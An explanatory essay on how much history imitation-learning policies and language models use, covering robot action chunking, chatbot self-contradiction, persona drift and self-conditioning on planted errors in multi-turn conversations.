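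Chunking improves robots' success rates considerably, and a common explanation is that it reproduces the consistency of human movement. Lazzati and colleagues tested this explanation with a delayed policy, which chooses one action at a time from an observation several steps old, without committing to a sequence of actions. On the 90 simulated Libero tasks, the ordinary policy that responds to the current observation succeeded in 68.9% of trials, the chunking policy in 89.2%, and the delayed policy in 94.0%. Consistency within a chunk therefore can't be the main reason chunking helps on these tasks.

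The researchers attribute part of the improvement to the older observation, which predicts human actions better and dates from a time when the robot had made fewer mistakes. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, the delayed policy reached 51.6%, below the 75.2% for chunking but above the 28.0% for the ordinary policy. A chunking policy used with a randomly varying delay reached 71.8%. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a policy trained on chunks learns to predict each action from observations of many ages, and benefits from combining these predictions.

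### Why more history can make a policy worse

*Behavioral Cloning Mystery* ruled out lack of data as an explanation for why history can hurt imitation. Its demonstrations come from a script that moves a simulated arm somewhat as people do, with smooth, varied paths and occasional mistakes, and that can produce new demonstrations throughout training. Compared with policies given only the current state, those also given the previous 24 states predicted the script's actions more accurately, but some completed the task less often. The paper cites earlier reports of the same problem, including a 2021 study by Mandlekar and colleagues.

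There are two main explanations, and the paper does not establish which is right. One is that the policy copies its own previous action. A robot arm that makes many decisions a second usually continues what it was just doing, so a policy can predict the demonstrations well by repeating its last action. When that policy controls the robot, nothing prompts it to start, stop or turn at the right moment. This resembles latching, but the policy may be using a shortcut rather than inferring anything about hidden knowledge.

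The other explanation is that training covers too few of the possible histories. Their number multiplies with every step, so a long history during use will probably differ from every history in training. For example, a robot adding two spoonfuls of sugar to a coffee might miss the sugar several times, which no demonstrator did. Its full history then looks unfamiliar, even though the coffee contains one spoonful, as it did halfway through every demonstration. Replacing the full history with a key frame of the first spoonful makes the robot's situation look like the demonstrations.

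*Aero-VPA* (2026) provides clear evidence of copying. Its policy, trained to fly a robot, copied the last velocity command it had received. When the researchers withheld that command, the policy used its measured velocity instead, which contains much the same information. Removing the copied signal is therefore not enough to prevent copying if the policy can recover that signal from another input.

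The experiments in *BPP* support the coverage explanation. In one simulated task, the robot enters a seven-digit code on buttons that change places between runs. The researchers trained the network further to recognise how many buttons the demonstrator had pressed, which should have helped if it had simply overlooked this information. Recognition did improve on new demonstrations, but on the robot's own runs it fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. The network had evidently learned to count from cues that appear only when an expert is in control. On the mug task, adding demonstrations at first worsened the policy that used regular past images, but with enough of them it matched the policy that used key frames.

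This last result seems to conflict with *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, where even unlimited data did not remove the problem. This may be because more demonstrations help only if they include situations like those the robot's own actions lead to. Several people with different habits demonstrated the mug task, whereas the script followed narrow paths, and even many more runs along those paths might never resemble the robot's mistakes.

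The effect of the longer window in the bar experiment also fits the coverage explanation better. The longer window reduced success on new bars but left it unchanged on familiar ones, whereas copying the previous action should have caused trouble with both. The two explanations are compatible, however, because poor coverage can explain why training never corrects a policy that relies on copying.

### Forgetting after a wrong turn

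A designer can also choose when to clear the history. *MOON* (2026) studies simulated robots that follow written directions through buildings. The researchers took four existing policies and looked for moments when the robot had just strayed more than two metres from its route. They continued each run twice from the same position, once with the full record of past images and once with only the directions and the current image. Clearing the record raised the success rate from 13.7% to 28.6% across 915 of these moments. When the robot was still on its route, clearing the record lowered the rate from 76.0% to 48.3%.

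The record might have hurt because it contained images of the wrong corridor. To test this, the researchers looked at 779 moments at least ten steps after the robot had left the route. Deleting only the images recorded after the robot strayed raised the success rate from 13.1% to 16.3%, while deleting the whole record raised it to 26.3%. Most of the harm therefore came from something other than those images.

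The robots had trouble turning. When a robot had just moved forward and strayed, an expert who knew the shortest way would have gone on without turning only 1.9% of the time. The policies did so 48.1% of the time with their records and 10.9% of the time after the records were cleared. They did not seem to be simply copying what the records showed, because shuffling the past images or replacing them with images from another building left almost all of the harm in place. Even a record filled with visual noise caused more than half of it. The researchers suggest that a long record had itself become a signal to keep going, because in training it always meant that an expert was on the right route.

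They then trained a second model to recognise when a robot is lost. When this model raises an alarm, the system clears the record and hands control to a policy trained to recover. On one benchmark, the complete system raised success from 63.8% to 69.0%. Clearing the record without using the recovery policy raised it only to 65.6%. Using the recovery policy without clearing the record gave 67.4%, which was not statistically significantly different from 69.0%. The timing of the clearing mattered more, since clearing alone reduced success to 58.2% when the same number of alarms came at random moments.

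### A person with a selective memory

An imitator that keeps part of the past behaves like a person who remembers some things and forgets others. Someone other than the demonstrator sets the rule for what to forget, so the rule is part of the definition of what the program imitates. Two developers with the same demonstrator and recordings can choose different rules and get different agents, each of which imitates perfectly by its own definition. Per-query and full-history imitation are the special cases in which the program keeps none or all of the past.

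When the summary is not sufficient, a policy trained on recordings again learns the pooled target, averaged over all the histories that leave the same summary. Suppose the summary records only how many spoonfuls of sugar are in the coffee. A demonstrator who has missed four times might hold the spoon differently. The summary doesn't include misses, so the policy changes its grip as often as demonstrators with that much sugar in the coffee did on average. It could repeat the same failed movement many times.

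A developer could instead ask what the demonstrator would do if given only the summary. The programmers who took over a puzzle every ten minutes were in this position. They knew they had missed the earlier work, so they spent time reading and checking. Similarly, a person who knows their memory is patchy might reopen a drawer to make sure it is empty. Demonstrators with intact memories rarely do this, so an imitator trained on their recordings won't learn to do it.

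The choice of summary also doesn't fully control what the imitator remembers. Li and colleagues note that a policy can store information in the robot's posture. A robot that leans slightly towards the correct slot while it waits can later read the answer from its joint positions, even if the summary is empty.

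## Whether answers in one conversation agree with each other

A robot can use its posture to record what it has done, but a chatbot that receives only the newest message has nowhere to keep such a record. Missing history only partly explains why early chatbots built on neural networks often contradicted themselves. Current language models usually receive the whole conversation and still contradict themselves, and an imitator without any history can be perfectly consistent on many subjects.

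### Two early chatbots

Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, trained a chatbot on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. When a person asked what its job was, it said it was a lawyer. The person then asked what it did, and it said it was a doctor.

The network had learned to predict each sentence from the one before it. Vinyals and Le point out that the input could instead contain the whole conversation so far, but they don't say what input the network received in this chat. If it was only the previous sentence, the word "lawyer" was not in the input when the network produced "doctor". If it included the earlier conversation, the input was longer than any the network had trained on.

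*A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2016) gives more examples, from a network trained on about 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation. The network gave its home as Los Angeles, Madrid or England and its age as 16 or 18, depending on the wording of the question. Each snippet contains a response and only the two turns before it, some context and a message. The paper's equations make the response depend on the message alone.

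Both systems were therefore close to per-query imitation. Their contradictions show what happens when the earlier answer is missing, but are weak evidence of how a network uses a history it can read.

Both teams describe methods that search for a highly probable reply, so the same input always gets the same reply. In the Leeds and York example, the imitator instead draws its answers at random and can contradict itself when the partner repeats a question. Accordingly, the inconsistent answers that Vinyals and Le report are to questions that are similar but not identical, probably because each wording has its own pooled target. Different people had answered "Where do you live now?" and "In which city do you live now?", so the most probable answer could be Los Angeles for one and Madrid for the other.

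### Missing answers, unused answers and mixed speakers

An imitator can also have its earlier answer in the input and fail to use it. Vinyals and Le trained a second chatbot on conversations from a computer helpdesk. In one sample, the user had told it that he was using Linux. The chatbot wrote that his machine had Linux on it, then asked in its next message whether he had Windows XP or Windows 7. Its message about Linux suggests that the user's answer was still in the input.

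*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) measured how often a network contradicted facts about its character. The network received a list of these facts and the conversation so far, then ranked 31 possible replies: the one a person had actually written, ten that agreed with it, ten that contradicted the character and ten chosen at random. When the reply concerned something the character had, such as a pet, the network ranked a contradicting reply first in 32.5% of cases, almost exactly the rate expected from random choice. Yet it ranked the real reply first 30.2% of the time, about nine times as often as chance. It had apparently learned what the reply should be about but not which facts it should contain. Contradictions were less common for likes (17.6%) and for attributes such as height (8.0%).

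Newer models make similar mistakes within a single reply. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) describes calculation tasks in which models such as DeepSeek V3.2 stated an answer and then explained it. Some explanations reached a different answer, usually with no mention of the conflict. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, using what it has already written as input, so that input included the first answer while the model wrote the explanation.

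A contradiction can also be an accurate imitation of the data. The film subtitles did not mark who was speaking, and Vinyals and Le treated every sentence as a reply to the previous one, although the same character often speaks several sentences in a row. In such a transcript, "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" may appear close together because two characters said them. A perfect imitator with the full history would reproduce that pattern. More history can't remove contradictions that come from mixing speakers unless the record also shows who said what.

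### How researchers count contradictions

Welleck and colleagues count two sentences as contradictory if the same person is unlikely to say both. "I'm a lawyer" and "I'm a doctor" qualify, even though a person could be both. To build their dataset, they had workers reduce sentences to simple facts, such as (I, have pet, dog). They then paired sentences whose facts conflicted. A program trained on these pairs classified new ones correctly 88% of the time.

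Conversations are harder to judge than pairs of sentences. In *I like fish, especially dolphins*, Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020) asked workers to continue real dialogues so that the last line contradicted something the same speaker had said before, and to mark the lines it contradicted. The resulting dataset, DECODE, has 17,713 such dialogues and an equal number without contradictions.

One study compared two kinds of contradiction detector: one that read the whole dialogue as a single text, and one that compared the last line separately with each earlier line by the same speaker. On dialogues that people had written, the whole-text detector was right 96.9% of the time and the pairwise detector 93.2%. The researchers then deleted the contradicted lines, which removed the contradictions. On these edited dialogues, the whole-text detector was right only 34.4% of the time, and the pairwise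 detector 78.4%. The whole-text detector had evidently learned what a contradicting line tends to sound like, without checking what the line contradicted.

Even the better detector raises many false alarms in ordinary conversation, where contradictions are rare. Nie and colleagues found 381 contradictions among 8,933 lines in 764 chats between people and bots. The researchers told some of the people to goad the bots into contradictions, so this 4% rate is not a natural one. The pairwise detector caught 74% of the contradictions, but only 24% of the lines it flagged were actual contradictions.

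A detector is also unreliable for evaluating a system that has used it to choose replies. When the researchers used the detector to pick among 40 candidate replies from a chatbot, it flagged 1.1% of the chosen replies as contradictory, while human judges flagged 25.6%.

Someone who checks each answer in isolation will miss many contradictions. *VISTA* (2025) tested models on 500 dialogues, half of which contained a contradiction. When its method checked claims with the full dialogue instead of without it, GPT-5's F1 score rose by 61.2 points. F1 combines the share of contradictions caught with the share of flagged contradictions that are real.

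### Longer conversations with language models

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measured contradictions in three small open models. Each model played a student, a patient in therapy or a partner in casual conversation, and received the earlier dialogue and a description of its character. For each role, the researchers generated about 800 conversations of 10, 20, 40 or 60 turns. A larger language model then judged whether each line contradicted the description and whether it contradicted any of the character's earlier lines.

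| Role | Model | Lines that contradict the description | Lines that contradict an earlier line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Llama 8B | 17.6% | 20.0% |
| Student | Gemma 2B | 48.9% | 7.2% |
| Student | Mistral 7B | 27.2% | 2.5% |
| Patient | Llama 8B | 34.3% | 31.9% |
| Patient | Gemma 2B | 33.5% | 1.6% |
| Patient | Mistral 7B | 13.7% | 3.6% |
| Casual partner | Llama 8B | 38.1% | 0.8% |
| Casual partner | Gemma 2B | 12.9% | 10.0% |
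| Casual partner | Mistral 7B | 4.5% | 1.6% |

In eight of the nine rows, the character agreed with its own earlier lines more often than with its description. A simulated patient might become cheerful after one piece of advice and then stay cheerful. These figures are rough, because human judges agreed with each other only about 70% of the time. They also come from small models, so they don't show how often the strongest models of 2026 contradict themselves.

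Researchers call a gradual departure from an assigned character *persona drift*. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), a 2024 experiment by a different Li and colleagues found significant drift in LLaMA-2-70B within eight rounds of conversation with itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports their proposed explanation that the original instructions influence the model less as the conversation grows because they make up a shrinking part of the input. If so, the model still has the information but doesn't use it enough.

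A larger test suggests that the content of a conversation matters as well as its length. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long work sessions, mostly programming, between people and AI assistants, with between 28 and 2,484 user turns each. At various points, they copied the conversation and asked a model an unrelated question in the copy, such as which programming language was its favourite, so that the question did not affect the session itself. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A model typically answered that it had no preferences after the filler, but might answer "Python" after the real session.

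A judge scored how closely each answer matched the usual manner of an AI assistant, from 0 to 3. 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower when the history was one session of 1,242 turns than when it was filler. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 dropped by 0.83 points, while its Opus 4.1 dropped by almost nothing. In a later test of models current in September 2026, Opus 5 dropped by 1.20 points and GPT-6 by hardly any, with Fable 5.1 in between.

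The drift was present at the first measurement in each session and did not grow afterwards. Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated work had about the same effect as the real sessions, so the models were not drawing on anything specific they had said earlier. They still identified themselves as AI assistants. The drift mainly affected how they talked about preferences, which their training had apparently settled less firmly.

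Ding and colleagues measured changes in manner, not contradictions of earlier statements. The size of the change also depends on which model judges it. Averaged over all sessions, some judging models found drift and others found the reverse. In the comparison of 23 models, every model read a transcript that a Claude model had produced, so the test does not show how most of them would drift in their own sessions.

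*The Assistant Axis* (2026) seems to conflict with this result. It found that programming conversations generally stayed stable and that drift was most common in conversations about therapy and philosophy. However, it tracked internal activity in three open models, whereas Ding and colleagues scored written answers, so the two studies may not have measured the same thing. Both results count against the idea that a longer history always makes a character steadier. An assistant that saw only the current question could not drift in this way.

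### A fixed character in place of history

Li, Galley and colleagues tried to make their Twitter chatbot consistent without giving it more of the conversation. They gave each of 74,003 users a *speaker vector*, a list of numbers that the network learned from that user's replies. The network used the chosen user's vector, along with the message, to generate each word of a reply. The vector serves the same purpose as the number Cohen proposed putting before each household's inputs.

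In principle, this solves the Leeds and York problem. A developer picks one demonstrator at random at the start of a conversation and keeps that person's vector throughout. If the network answers correctly for each person, the result is the same as with full-history imitation. The network doesn't need to read its earlier answers to stay consistent about facts settled before the conversation began, because the vector already determines those answers.

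The vectors helped only a little. The researchers wrote 24 pairs of questions whose answers should agree, and five judges compared the chatbot's answers with and without vectors. Leaving out ties, the judges rated the version with vectors at least somewhat more consistent in 56.7% of cases. One sample user consistently said he was from England, lived in London and had studied business. Another gave Indonesia as his home and then said he was from England, and he named both business and psychology as his subject.

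A user's vector can encode only what the data reveal about that user. Many users had probably never mentioned on Twitter what they studied, and the network fills such gaps with similar users' answers, so it again imitates a mixture of people, though a narrower one than the whole population. The comparison was also harder than it looks, because a chatbot that always gives the most common answer can be consistent without resembling anyone. For example, Li and colleagues observe that "I'm not pregnant" is an excellent answer on behalf of a large population.

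A written description is the usual substitute today. Models often contradict it, as the table above shows, but repeating it close to the question may help. Ding and colleagues inserted a reminder of about 78 tokens, or pieces of words, after the long sessions. It stated that the model was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and included a short example of the desired format. Scores on their programming-related questions returned almost to the maximum for nearly every model. But the reminder almost gave the model the answers to questions about preferences, and repeating the instructions in another form worked equally well.

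Training can make a character more stable than a description alone can. Abdulhai and colleagues rewarded Llama 8B for lines that agreed with its description. Its agreement score rose by 58.5% in casual conversation, by 37.6% when it played a patient and by 20.6% when it played a student, and stayed high in longer conversations. A model judge supplied both the rewards and the scores, so the DECODE result is a reason for some caution, but human raters also found an improvement. In *Point of Order* (2025), which simulates speakers in civic meetings, training on the speakers' own words reduced the average change in how recognisable they were from 0.128 to 0.080. The history strengthened the character in that setting, as later turns were often easier to attribute to the right speaker than earlier ones, perhaps because the growing transcript looked more like the training data.

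None of these methods covers what the speakers decide during the conversation. A per-query imitator of a woman who lives in Leeds names the right city every time. But suppose a partner asks whether she can meet on Tuesday or Thursday, and the imitator picks Tuesday because either day suits her. When the partner later asks, "Which day did we say?", neither the question nor a description of her life contains the answer. The imitator has the same problem with a promise it made, a name it invented for a character in a story, or a lie it told about where she lives.

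A developer could settle some choices beforehand by writing them into the description, such as which number she will pick if asked or what she will call an imaginary dog. The description can't include her answer to an offer the partner hasn't made yet. The developer could add the agreed day once she has chosen it, but the description would then be a running summary of the conversation, and the imitator would no longer be per-query.

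### When agreement preserves a mistake

An imitator that can read its earlier claim may repeat it even if it is false. Suppose an imitator gives the right train time with probability 0.8 and the same wrong time otherwise, and a user asks three times. If each answer is independent, as with per-query imitation, all three are wrong in only 0.8% of conversations. The answers disagree in 48% of conversations, which lets the user see that something is wrong. Across all conversations, the majority answer is right 89.6% of the time. If the imitator always repeats its first answer, all three are wrong in 20% of conversations, and the user never sees a disagreement. Independent answers don't help if the person being imitated has a settled false belief, because the imitator will repeat the mistake even without a history.

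Some demonstrators check the timetable and correct themselves, and a perfect imitator with the full history would do so as often as they do. The usual measures of consistency can discourage this, because a correction contradicts an earlier line. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise people who change their minds for good reasons. A simulated patient who has begun to recover would also score lower.

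*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes rely too much on what is already in the conversation. In one real conversation, a user had received code that used a method called UMAP and asked for t-SNE instead. When the model was given its earlier reply, it carried over a setting that was wrong for t-SNE, but it wrote correct code without that reply.

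The researchers tested four models, including GPT-5.2, on real conversations and had GPT-5 compare the replies. Replacing each of the assistant's earlier replies with a one-sentence summary often produced answers at least as good as those from the full history. Much of the history's value lay in the user's messages. Omitting only the assistant's replies reduced quality modestly, while removing the entire history reduced it substantially, although 36.4% of the later messages made sense on their own.

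*TurnBench-MS* (2025) found that models playing a reasoning game over many turns rarely corrected a wrong conclusion once they had reached it. They may have kept the conclusion because they had already stated it, but models that couldn't find their error would behave the same way. The result therefore doesn't show that models stick to claims they would reject if given the question without the earlier turns.

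### An experiment to separate the causes

A researcher could separate the three sources of contradiction by training an imitator on an invented population in which 70% live in Leeds and 30% in York. In each training conversation, an interviewer asks where the person lives, changes the subject, and later asks again. In 10% of the conversations, the researcher secretly switches to another person, chosen at random, before the second question.

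Two people drawn at random from this population name different cities 42% of the time. Contradictions therefore appear in 10% of 42%, or 4.2%, of the training conversations, and a perfect full-history imitator would contradict itself equally often. Any excess comes from a failure to learn or use the record. If the trained imitator contradicted itself in 12% of conversations, mixed speakers would explain 4.2 percentage points and the failure to use the earlier answer the other 7.8. With only the current question and answers drawn at random, the rate should rise to 42%, which shows how many contradictions come from leaving out the history.

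The researcher could then change the first answer in the record from "Leeds" to "York" and see whether the second answer changes too. If it doesn't, the imitator isn't using the record. To test whether the problem is the distance between the first answer and the second question, the researcher could quote the answer right next to the question, or separate them with filler of varying length, like that of Ding and colleagues. *SPASM* (2026) asks its test questions in separate calls to the model so that they don't influence the rest of the conversation.

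Nobody knows how often the training data of existing language models mix speakers, so the researcher would need another baseline, such as how often real people contradict themselves when asked the same pairs of questions. Half of the questions should concern settled facts, such as the character's home town, and half something agreed during the conversation, such as the day of a meeting. The researcher would give the model both halves with and without a description of the character, and with and without the history. If the argument about settled facts is right, the description alone will be enough to keep answers about the home town consistent, but only the history will help with the day of the meeting.

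## Whether mistakes in the record cause more mistakes

An imitator that looks back through a conversation to find the day of a meeting also reads every mistake it has made so far. Its training rarely prepares it for this, because recordings of the demonstrator contain only the demonstrator's mistakes. This is the exposure bias described in the first section.

A perfect imitator has no exposure bias under either definition. Learned imitators do, and mistakes reach the two kinds by different routes.

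### How a mistake comes back

A per-query imitator's past mistakes can affect its answers only if the user or the environment puts them into a later input. Suppose a user asks for a hundred capital cities, one at a time, and the imitator wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia. The next question is about Peru, and the mistake has no effect on the answer. If the imitator gets 1% of such questions wrong, it makes one mistake per hundred questions on average, regardless of its earlier answers. But the user might ask, "How long is the flight from the capital, Sydney, to Perth?", which makes the mistake part of the input. In robotics, nearly every mistake affects later inputs. After a robot knocks over a cup, its next image shows a fallen cup, and if no demonstrator ever knocked one over, its training included nothing like that image.

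A full-history imitator can receive mistakes in the same way, and "Sydney" from its own earlier answer also stays in its input after the user has moved on to Peru. But having that answer in the input also lets it detect and retract the mistake, whereas a per-query imitator can't correct an earlier answer that isn't in its input.

### Two bounds on compounding errors

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how badly errors can compound. Let ε be the imitator's average error rate per step on the demonstrator's own runs, and T the number of steps in a run. When the imitator acts for itself, its expected number of errors is at most T²ε. In favourable cases, where it recovers from each mistake immediately, the limit is Tε. For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.0001, the two limits are 1 error and 0.01 errors.

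The extra factor of T arises because one mistake can lead to mistakes at every later step. An average error rate of 0.0001 over 100 steps means 0.01 wrong choices per run. Suppose these all fall on the first step, so 1% of runs begin with a mistake. If that mistake takes the imitator somewhere the demonstrator never went, the imitator has no training for the rest of the run and may go wrong at all 100 steps. If it does, the expected number of errors per run is 1% of 100, or 1.

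Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reached a more favourable result by looking at whole runs. They study behavioural cloning with *log loss*, which penalises the imitator at each step by −log of the probability it gave to the demonstrator's action. By the chain rule, the sum of these penalties over a run measures how improbable the imitator finds the demonstrator's whole sequence of choices. Suppose the engineer picks the best of N candidate policies using n recorded runs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

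D² ≤ 2 log(N/δ) / n

Here D² is the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator's distribution over whole runs and the demonstrator's. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they have nothing in common. The number of steps does not appear in the bound, so with a million candidates, 1,000 recordings and δ at 1%, D² is at most 0.037 for runs of any length. If the demonstrator also always does the same thing in the same situation, at most 15% of the imitator's runs contain an action the demonstrator would not take.

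The result depends on several assumptions:

- The demonstrator's policy is one of the candidates. (Foster and colleagues also have a version for cases where this is only approximately true.)
- The number of candidates does not grow with the length of the run. This is reasonable if one set of parameters serves every step, as in a language model. If the engineer instead fits a separate policy for each of 100 steps, with a thousand options each time, the bound in the example rises to 1.39 and says very little.
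- To turn the distance into a loss of performance, the total reward for a run needs a fixed maximum. If each step can earn a point, that maximum is T, and the possible loss grows in proportion to T.

The guarantee is also weaker for demonstrators who act partly at random, as people do. For them, the number of recordings needed can grow with T² if every step counts towards the score.

Both results can be true because the same average error rate can describe very different imitators. A rate of 0.0001 over 100 steps might mean one mistake in 1% of runs, or a hundred mistakes in 0.01% of runs. Ross and Bagnell start from the average, so they have to allow for the case in which 1% of runs contain a mistake and each mistake ruins everything after it. Foster and colleagues limit the share of runs that contain any mistake at all. Recordings of the demonstrator are enough to estimate this share, because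 until the first mistake the imitator and the demonstrator have done the same things and reached the same situations. The proof treats the rest of the run after that mistake as lost, so the later theorem shows that the first mistake becomes rare with enough data, not that mistakes are harmless.

In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that longer runs did not widen the gap between imitator and expert. Their results for generated text were less clear.

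The theorem's "state" can be anything the policy receives, including the whole history. A full-history imitator needs a larger set of candidates, because there are more ways to respond to a history than to a single message, and a larger set weakens the bound. A per-query imitator can use a smaller set, but no candidate in it will match a person who uses their memory. Neither theorem covers self-delusion, because both assume the imitator receives everything the demonstrator acts on.

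### When the error rate changes after a mistake

In an invented example, an imitator works through 100 steps with an error rate of 1%, so it makes one error on average. A second imitator also starts at 1%, but its first error raises the rate to 10% for the rest of the run, and it makes about 4.3 errors on average. Both complete 37% of their runs without any error, because they differ only after the first one. Counting flawless runs would therefore miss the difference, but measuring the error rate at each step would reveal it. Averaged over many runs, the second imitator's rate climbs to 6.7% by step 100.

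Errors can also follow errors without one causing another. Suppose 90% of a firm's bookkeepers get 1% of entries wrong and the other 10% get 20% wrong. The average error rate is 2.9%. After one wrong entry, there is a 69% chance that the bookkeeper is one of the careless 10%, so the chance of an error in the next entry is 14%. A perfect full-history imitator of these bookkeepers also becomes much more likely to err after its first error. Its average rate over many runs still stays at 2.9% from the first entry to the last, but its errors are concentrated in some runs. It completes 100 entries without an error in 33% of runs, compared with 5% for an imitator that makes each entry separately at the average error rate.

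A higher error rate after an error is therefore not enough to show that the record does harm. An average error rate that rises over the course of a run is better evidence, although the length of the record might also explain it. To find out whether the errors themselves are responsible, researchers have to insert errors into the record deliberately.

### Planted errors in a running total

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task so simple that language models almost always get a single step right. The model receives a list of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user sends a word, and the model adds its number to a running total and replies with only the new total. If the user sends "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

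The scoring separates new errors from old ones. A turn counts as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong. For example, a model that replies 90 and then 59 has made one error.

The researchers first tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, fewer than half of the runs were still flawless after 15 turns. With a constant error rate of 1% per turn, half would still have been flawless after 68 turns. Accuracy on individual turns therefore fell as the conversation went on.

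To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier replies were correct, any loss of accuracy had to come from the length of the record. Small models lost accuracy, larger ones lost less, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect. When the researchers planted more errors, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, even for the largest models. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors *self-conditioning*.

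Sinha and colleagues planted the errors themselves, so the result can't be due to some runs being harder than others. The models may still have reacted to the errors as the bookkeepers' imitator would. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict likely text continues an error-filled record with more errors, which they describe as a drift towards a personality that makes errors. Expecting more errors would be reasonable if the record's author were unknown, but it is a poor inference here because the planted errors aren't evidence of how well the model can add.

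Telling Gemma3 models to work step by step did not remove the effect. Asking models to check their earlier total before each answer made the Gemma3 models more accurate early on, but the extra text filled the space available for input, and their accuracy later collapsed. Two other changes worked much better.

Versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before they answer were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier reply in the record was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, as the researchers noticed. The researchers also say that reinforcement learning, which rewards these models for success at tasks, may have weakened their tendency to continue whatever the record contains. If so, the models avoid self-conditioning partly because they are no longer pure imitators.

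The other was a *sliding window*, which keeps only the most recent turns in the input. The shorter the window, the longer Gemma3 12B stayed accurate. The window removes no necessary information here, because the next total depends only on the last total, the new word and the list. Even in this task, it does not repair a total that is already wrong, because the model calculates the next total from it.

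Sinha and colleagues looked for evidence from less artificial tasks by reading annotated failures of AI agents on three benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, for example because the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. These estimates are rough because people can often disagree about which of an agent's steps were mistakes. An agent may also repeat a failed action simply because it can't find a better one.

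### One wrong number, carried forward

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), a follow-up from October 2026, reaches a different conclusion about what a wrong number in the record does. In its test, Qwen3-8B kept a ledger for 400 steps with its reasoning mode off. Each reply included a counter of the entries so far, and the model could read all its earlier replies. The model never got the counter wrong in 20 runs on each of two machines.

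In a second experiment, Serval changed one counter in the model's record, somewhere after step 100, to a value 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong value and never corrected it. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to that count within two steps in all 20 runs.

Under Sinha and colleagues' scoring, the replies after the altered counter would contain no new errors, because each adds 1 to the one before, but every reply still gives the wrong count. So a mistake can persist without making the model less accurate at each step. The instructions asked the model to continue the count, and a person who had copied down the wrong number would probably also carry on from it.

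The ledger also shows that a record can do harm without containing any mistakes. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every message, the counter failed in all 20 runs on both machines. In a later series of 200-step runs, it failed in 15 of 20. A reminder of the true count before each message prevented all failures, while 19 of 20 runs had errors with neutral text of the same length. A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, eight returned to the true count for at least five steps, but four of those later lost it again.

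The reminders came from the experimenter, who knew the right answer, but a deployed system would need another trustworthy source for them. The study also covers one small model family and a counter that only goes up by one, so it is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

### The same instructions, at once or in pieces

In ordinary use, a model's early mistakes often come from answering before it has enough information. To test this, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 instructions for tasks such as programming, arithmetic and summarising into pieces. One instruction asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then reveals the other facts one at a time. A model that answers before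 it is told about the melting will give three hours instead of the correct five.

The researchers tested 15 models in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions arrived in pieces than when the model received the original instruction at once. Models that received all the pieces in one message kept 95% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces does not explain the drop. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 also deteriorated, unlike the Qwen3 reasoning models in the running-total test.

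Most of the drop was in reliability. The models' best runs were only 16% worse than before, but the gap between best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed full solutions too early, filled in missing details with assumptions, and then relied too heavily on those first attempts.

They also tested whether it helps to repeat the user's information, either in one final message or at every turn. The table gives average scores out of 100 on four of the tasks.

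| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Pieces over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Pieces over several turns, all repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Pieces over several turns, repeated at every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The second and fourth rows are the most useful comparison here. In both, the last message contains everything the model needs. In the fourth row, the model can also read the earlier conversation, and it scores 14 to 18 points lower. A system that discarded the earlier conversation would be in the same position as the model in the second row.

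The comparison doesn't show which part of the earlier conversation caused the harm. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the main problem is that models misunderstand what users mean. On that view, the early wrong answers may be a result of the misunderstanding rather than the reason it continues.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of the model's own replies separately, using the same kind of split instructions with newer models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B). After each conversation, they replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages as they were, and had the model write its final answer again. This raised scores by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a smaller set of 264 conversations,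 it raised them by 0.069. Repeating the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply raised scores in that set by 0.068, so the benefit didn't come from shortening the record.

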